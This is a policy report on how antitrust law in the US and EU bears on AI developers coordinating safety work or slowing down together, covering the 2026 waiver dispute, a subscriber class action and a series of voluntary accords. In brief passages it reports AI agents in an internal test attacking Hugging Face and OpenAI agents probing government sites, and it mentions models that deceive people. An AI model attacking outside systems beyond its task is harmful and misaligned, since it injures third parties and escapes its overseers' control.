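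The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and later asked for comments on a replacement. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended restoring the 20 per cent zone and adding a 25 per cent zone for research. An agreement among all the leading developers would exceed both limits. It could still be legal, but its members would have no assurance of that in advance.

### Asking the government first

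Companies can use a procedure called a business review to ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before. A favourable reply describes only the department's present intentions, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

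Reviews often take months, so they are of little use in an emergency. A group could submit its whole scheme for review in advance, including the tests that would start a pause and the conditions for ending it. A small group would probably find it easier to agree on a scheme detailed enough to submit. Several experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce favoured reviews or other agency guidance over a special exemption.

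The agencies can also issue guidance for a whole industry. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to sharing information about cyber attacks, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. AI developers could apply the same reasoning to warnings about weaknesses in models or attempts to misuse them. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes, the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

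Guidance still left companies exposed to private lawsuits. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain information for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that some AI safety research may already fall within this exemption, but recommends an explicit rule for AI.

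Part of the obstacle may be companies' caution rather than the law itself. Just Security reports testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. Commercial rivalry may also hold companies back, according to the same article. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That may well be true of testing and warnings, but the argument is less convincing for a joint limit on development.

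### When the government requires a pause

A law that required developers to stop at a certain level of capability would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near future. Such a law would work for any number of developers within the government's jurisdiction.

Official encouragement does not exempt an agreement between rivals from US antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials knew of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Developers that agreed on a pause at a government meeting, or after signing a voluntary accord, would also lack immunity unless a statute protected them.

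Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers one such route. Felstead notes that it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government would have to connect the safety agreement to national defence, and the companies would depend on the president to start the process.

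A government agency could also supervise standards that an industry writes. Brookings cites FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NERC, which develops standards for preventing blackouts under a federal energy regulator. For AI, developers could contribute expertise while the agency made the final decision on any limit. The developers' legal protection would depend on how much power Congress gave the agency.

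### Article 101 and the European exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If an agreement's purpose is plainly harmful, as with a limit on production, the European Commission doesn't have to prove its effects. An agreement that breaks the rule is void, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

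Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 allows companies to defend any kind of agreement, at least in principle. They must show that the agreement meets all four conditions of the exemption in its third paragraph:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
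- It does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Developers could argue that a pause promotes technical progress by making AI safer, and that consumers benefit because they are among the people it protects. They would then have to explain why a milder restriction would not be enough. The last condition, that the agreement not eliminate competition, gets harder to meet as more of the market joins. Developers that stopped competing on capability might point out that they still competed on price and service, but if all of them joined, there would be no outsider left to put competitive pressure on them.

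The exemption has been hard to use for agreements that protect the public. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by electricity producers to close five old coal-fired power stations together, because it concluded that the expected rise in electricity prices outweighed the benefits of cleaner air. The producers would have cut output to reduce harm to outsiders, which is also the purpose of an AI pause. A much larger danger could change the balance if the developers could provide evidence of its size.

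### The carmakers that agreed not to do better

In 2021 the European Commission decided a case about cooperation on a technology that protects the public. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had worked together on systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can use more fluid between refills and so remove more pollution. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They could clean exhaust better than the law required, but for about five years they avoided competing to do so.

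The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million (about $1 billion). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices, so the case established that an agreement to hold back technical development could itself be a cartel. But the Commission told the companies that it had no concerns about their agreements on a common design for the tank's filler neck and on quality standards for the fluid.

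An AI safety standard could create the same problem if developers agreed not to exceed it. Suppose they agreed to test each model for two months and no longer, and not to advertise better safeguards. They would have stopped competing on safety, as the carmakers stopped competing on clean exhaust. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to accusations of fixing quality under American law.

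A minimum standard that leaves every member free to do more is much easier to defend. Developers could agree on the least testing a model needs and still compete to offer a safer one. A pacing agreement fits this pattern less well, because it sets a minimum level of caution by limiting capability, which is also a form of technical development. Cleaner cars would have benefited the carmakers' customers with no added danger to anyone, whereas developers in a pacing agreement would argue that more capable models are themselves dangerous.

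## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver for AI developers

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left AI developers with little official advice on what they could agree to without legal risk. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked the government for an antitrust waiver, an assurance or exemption that would shield specified cooperation between rivals from antitrust liability. OpenAI considered a waiver unnecessary, and the FTC's chairman found the idea suspicious. Within a week of the request, four subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals.

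### How the question reached Washington

aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that the withdrawal of the guidelines had "left millions of businesses in the dark". In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what a replacement should contain. They accepted comments until May but had issued nothing by July. Anthropic had said publicly that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI developers could work together on safety standards.

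Amodei made his request on 12 September, in the essay that also proposed embedded evaluators and a slower pace of development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers, or at least made them possible. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

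The essay's main aim was a promise to slow down, which a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October some AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

### What a waiver would add

People can want legal certainty for safety talks even if they believe the talks are legal, because a company might still lose a very expensive lawsuit over them. For example, a developer might value regular talks at $10 million a year and see a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 billion in court. Its expected loss would be $20 million, so it would stay away, although it thinks it would almost certainly win.

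This caution is a bigger obstacle to agreement in a large group. If each developer independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the legal risk, the chance that all of them accept it is 51 per cent in a group of three but only 11 per cent in a group of ten.

Felstead proposes an explicit rule on AI safety research and an amendment to protect temporary pauses. These statutory changes would reduce this risk more than agency guidance, which wouldn't stop customers from suing. According to Mondaq, an agency can say how it interprets an existing exemption but can't create a new one, although judges may find its guidance persuasive.

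Even a broad waiver would leave other legal problems. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, export controls, state AI laws and the duties that directors owe to their companies. A shareholder might object to a pause even if competition law allowed it.

### Cooperation without a waiver

Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety more than a general agreement to slow or stop development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

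Lehane and Amodei therefore disagreed less about the law than they seemed to. Rivals can probably compare safety tests without a waiver but need one before they limit how fast they develop models.

Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety. He promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

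Jonathan Kanter, who once held the same post, agreed that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. He also argued that AI companies don't have to coordinate to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing law could deal with dangerous, unvetted or defective products.

Kanter's second argument matters more for a pacing agreement, because it implies that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. If liability and customers' demands already make caution profitable, each company can slow down alone. Askell and colleagues found those incentives weak in AI, and the developers' employees said that competition prevented any one company from slowing down. Kanter may be right about what the law should require of each company, but a company can still lose business by being as careful as the law requires.

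### Protection for the leading companies

Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect themselves from challengers, according to The Indian Express. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Some lawmakers also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, PYMNTS reported.

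Gomez has a commercial interest of his own, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticised. But he doesn't seem to oppose cooperation in general, because Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI two months later.

The quantity model gives a rough test of Ferguson's argument. Suppose eight equal developers compete, and three of them receive an exemption that they abuse by acting as a single firm. The table shows the three developers' combined profit if regulation drives out the other five and if it does not, as a multiple of their combined profit when all eight compete.

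| | Five rivals remain | Regulation removes the five |
|---|---|---|
| **The three compete with one another** | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| **The three act as one firm** | 0.55 | 6.75 |

With five strong rivals outside the agreement, the three lose 45 per cent of their profit by acting together, because the outsiders take the sales they give up. The exemption raises their profit only when something prevents the outsiders from taking those sales. This supports Ferguson's suspicion of the combination of exemption and regulation, though most of the gain comes from the regulation. If the three were so far ahead that the other five hardly competed with them, an exemption alone could raise their profit by a third.

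An antitrust waiver for ten companies could harm customers nearly as much as one for three, even though smaller groups can sustain agreements more easily. If every firm in the industry joins and δ is 0.60, three firms can sustain full restraint, which cuts total output by a third. Ten firms can sustain only a looser limit, but it still cuts output by about 30 per cent because ten competing firms produce more than three to begin with.

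If the law allows executives to discuss safety together, they could also reach an understanding about prices, and it might outlast the meetings. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, prices among four firms stayed fairly high even after the players stopped talking. However, those players could discuss anything, so an agenda limited to safety, with a government lawyer in the room, should reduce the danger.

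Members of a safety body could also hurt rivals without discussing prices. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. The same article cites Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led group that looks for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Its members get exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and an analysis in ProMarket argued that the arrangement might violate the Sherman Act.

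A waiver could guard against some of this by letting any qualified developer join and leaving each member free to set its own prices and release dates. That freedom would be compatible with agreements on warnings and tests, but it would rule out most pacing agreements.

### Four subscribers sue

On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). *Buist v. Anthropic* is a proposed class action in a federal court in northern California, on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs make one claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

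The plaintiffs describe Amodei's essay as an offer. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) lists the responses they allege were acceptances. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to a standards body he had proposed in July.

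The plaintiffs also allege that the companies coordinated privately before the essay appeared. They cite Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks and a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They say a working group from the companies had met regularly since July.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety fears are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation. In Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability.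 Their argument closely follows the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers, which left it to Congress to decide whether competition is too dangerous.

These plaintiffs say they will pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition, whereas customers in most price-fixing cases complain that they paid more. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and triple damages would come to $720 million.

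The plaintiffs concede that no effect on the models has appeared yet, because development takes months. But they argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and when they plan to release models.

The loss may be hard to prove. In another case, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the consumers had offered no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers face the same difficulty unless a developer's own records show that it postponed a model because of the agreement.

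### Are public statements an agreement?

Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that every factual source in the complaint is a public statement by a named executive or a press report. The complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

Section 1 requires what the Supreme Court has called a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Four rivals backing one proposal within a day looks more like an agreement than four companies slowing down without saying anything. But the public statements didn't specify how fast progress should be, when the slowdown would start or how long it would last. Altman's firmest commitment was to admit evaluators, which OpenAI could do alone, and Musk could have been endorsing an opinion rather than agreeing to act. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests that he thought the coordination had not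 yet begun.

Stan reports that the plaintiffs instead treat that request as proof that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a developer that asks the government for permission will create evidence against itself. Developers would then have a reason to say less in public, which would make their cooperation harder to check.

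The evidence is stronger against some defendants than others. Lehane named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as taking part in the private talks, so the claim against SpaceXAI seems to depend heavily on Musk's post.

In November Noël Wise, a judge in the same district, let a similar claim proceed on very different evidence. Customers accuse Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which together had over 91 per cent of world revenue from DRAM memory chips, of restricting supply. An appeals court had rejected an earlier case against the same three companies in 2022. This time the customers alleged simultaneous production cuts and a coordinated withdrawal from older chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). Wise compared this to "hawks flying in formation" and wrote that it went beyond rivals watching one another.

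Unlike the chip buyers, the AI subscribers can point to a public proposal, but they have almost no parallel conduct to cite, whereas the chip buyers had a good deal. The DRAM ruling so far helps the subscribers only if the AI developers start to delay their models at about the same time. The ruling also shows that a group of three can face a lawsuit even if it has left no written agreement.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and send the claims against it to arbitration. The subscribers opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI leave. That decision did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything. The court had set a first case conference for 23 December, and no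 ruling on the strength of the claims appears to have come before then.

### Congress, the agencies and the White House accord

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would protect warnings between developers about these threats, but not a promise to slow down.

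Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating possible language for it, mostly about chip exports. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Developers would owe this duty to the government, so they could comply without agreeing on anything with their rivals.

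The Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety cooperation in September, but neither that guidance nor a replacement for the withdrawn guidelines seems to have appeared by early December.

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September has a clause on regular meetings but gives the companies no antitrust exemption. The accord is voluntary, so it offers no more protection than the officials' approval did in the 1940 oil case. Signing it also doesn't complete the formal procedure that section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires.

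Attending the meetings is probably safe. The federal appeals court that covers California held in a 2015 case about musical instruments that going to trade association meetings does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. Promises the companies make to one another there could still be unlawful. They could safely use the meetings to ask officials jointly for a binding limit, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals from lobbying together for a law.

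## What AI developers have agreed so far, and whether they kept to it

Since 2023, AI developers have signed several joint documents on safety, most of them at a government's invitation. They have promised to test their models, publish information and work with outside auditors. They have not yet promised one another to slow down, so their record is better evidence about common standards than about pacing agreements.

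### The pause letter of 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new developer, xAI, four months later.

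No developer announced a pause, but that April Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons, and an outsider could easily have mistaken this for compliance.

Amodei now argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. The letter is weak evidence about group size, because the developers never made an agreement they could break.

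### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House (2023) presented the commitments as steps companies could take while it worked on regulation.

The companies promised to test models before release, guard against cyber attacks and insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). But *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* pointed out that they may already have been doing most of this. A company gives up very little by promising to do what it already does, so keeping that promise would not show that it could resist a real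 temptation to defect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 53 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

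These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from compliance. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and a careless company might publish a good policy and ignore it. Still, rivals that have to trust one another can rely only on what they can confirm, and the companies did poorly by that standard.

Soon after the first commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the Forum's aims as safety research, best practices, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and others. In 2026, three of the founders began using the Forum to exchange information about the copying of their models. Cooperation of this kind needs little enforcement because it also protects the companies' own businesses.

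The commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below its threshold. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, and their number later rose to 20.

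By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Many companies did not say what level of capability would make them pause development. Without such a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise to hold a model back.

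A low score on this test shows that a framework is weak by the researchers' standards, but it doesn't show that the company broke a commitment. Missed deadlines are clearer evidence of that. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six months.

Other alleged breaches have been harder to settle. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing information about its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and the signatories had given nobody the authority to rule on the dispute.

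### Testing before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on frontier AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). The order led to a voluntary framework for testing models up to 30 days before public release. The blogger Goryachev lists four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

He contrasts this framework with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed in late July. Its members define their own security standards. The smaller group seems to have accepted a more specific duty, but the groups also had different purposes. The government's framework was for companies with the most capable models, while most members of the alliance would have no such model to submit.

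### The proposals of July and September 2026

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July could not bind their employers. Amodei used their phrase in his essay of 12 September and proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps did not have to happen strictly in that order.

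Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting outsiders watch a company is not the same as slowing it down, and that everything in the plan that would slow Anthropic depended on others. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to make its own slowdown depend on others in this way.

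The replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis committed their companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Four company heads favoured a slower pace, but only Anthropic and OpenAI made a firm commitment, which was to admit evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both partly kept that promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls it excellent but thinks it "has not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company.

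METR had begun a study at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of the company, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Rivals would therefore have had little means of checking METR's conclusion.

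Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary evaluators can work at all. Supervisors sit inside banks because governments put them there and can impose heavy fines. He expects developers to capture evaluators who lack that backing, as the energy company Enron captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also thinks evaluators will want jobs at the companies they assess, where the pay is much higher. METR's experience doesn't settle the question, because METR has published a finding about a sensitive subject but has not yet had to accuse its host of breaking an agreement with rivals.

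### The planned standards authority

Hassabis proposed in July that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead alone and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

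They modelled the authority on FINRA, whose power over brokers comes largely from the law. Most brokers have to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels can lose its business. A developer expelled from a private AI authority could keep selling its models. Unless customers or regulators require membership, the authority will depend on publicity and on what members would lose by leaving.

### The White House accord

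On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports.

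The heads of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed, although two weeks earlier he had said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Companies can evidently sign such an accord without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

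The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December administration officials met all six companies and announced the dates below, as CNA (2026) reported.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will put internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
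| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

All the deadlines were still in the future when the officials announced them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so they had less left to do than the others. CNA did not report that any company had completed a step.

A company could meet every deadline and still do very little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and write its own standards, so two companies could both comply while running tests of very different quality. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and develop common standards, which might eventually remove these differences.

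### Who signed the Paris Call

Reports differ on who signed the Paris Call of 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian prime minister's list of six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. Libnanews (2026) mentions seven companies, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the governments.

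Most of the confusion seems to come from treating attendees as signatories. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), executives of seven companies took part in the meeting, in person or by video, as did Japan's head of government. The other three companies could have signed without attending. Japan may have expressed support without signing, or it may have signed after Canada issued its list, since the declaration remained open to new signatories. Canada's list is the most reliable guide to the first signatories.

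The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to have ways to shut the models down. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public collection. That would make it easier to compare developers and to notice when one had published nothing.

The French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. A month later, it was still too early to judge compliance.

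### Companies that slowed down alone

Developers have slowed down more on their own initiative than any agreement has required. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100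 others. Smaller research projects continue.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay a new model by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something. Anthropic continued to release other models in September and November.

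Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. If a new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster than the last one did, the wait would delay progress by about 2.3 days. Amodei wants a law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, which would mean a delay of 10 to 15 days on the same assumption. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to check that it observes the 14 days, and the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt.

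Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down too, and within days the company paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also asked other developers to promise never to build superintelligence if it meant losing human control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts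 the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely pieces.

OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that developers calculate perplexity differently. They may, for example, divide text differently. If two models both have a perplexity of 16 per word, a developer that measures whole words would report 16, while one that splits every word into two pieces would report 4 per piece. Rivals would have to agree on such details before they could use perplexity as a common limit.

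A company that pauses by itself can start again whenever it likes without breaking a promise to its rivals, so these pauses don't show whether developers could keep a pacing agreement. They do show that racing isn't always a developer's best choice, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it always is. For example, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop thieves from taking its model weights, and OpenAI had just suffered a series of embarrassing incidents.

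### Would competition make AI safe anyway?

Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers will make their products safe for commercial reasons, without needing an agreement. In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

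Zuckerberg signed the White House accord two weeks later. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because the accord begins by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). He welcomed the accord because audits should give people more confidence in what each company builds.

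Amodei describes a similar process, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible when skilled staff are scarce. It also needs no agreement between developers and works with any number of them.

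But customers and recruits can only reward what they can see. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test, so no customer had bought a faulty product, and the immediate harm fell on other companies. A developer can also use a dangerous model in its own research for months before selling it. Commercial pressure therefore gives developers a stronger reason to make a chatbot reliable than to slow the development of its successor. Amodei himself doesn't think the race to the top is enough, and says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

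### Have smaller groups agreed to more?

The table lists the joint efforts by number of companies, starting with the smallest.

| Agreement | Companies | What each must do | Who checks | What follows a breach | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards authority (planned) | 3 | Not yet settled | Outside auditors, under the plan | Not yet settled | None, as it has not started |
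| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4 founders | Cooperate on research and share information | No outside body | No public penalty | Some sharing about copying in 2026 |
| US testing framework, 2026 | 4 | Allow tests up to 30 days before release | US government | No penalty, as it is voluntary | No public assessment |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | No legal penalty | First deadlines on 31 December |
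| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Disclose risks, allow outside tests and give warnings | Independent experts | No stated penalty | Too early to judge |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect weights, label content and share information | No appointed body | No stated penalty | Average score of 53% for disclosure |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a framework and hold back models that are too risky | Mainly each company | No stated penalty | 12 frameworks, scoring 8–35% for quality |
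| Open Secure AI Alliance, 2026 | 40 | Follow standards that members define | No known outside body | No known penalty | No public assessment |

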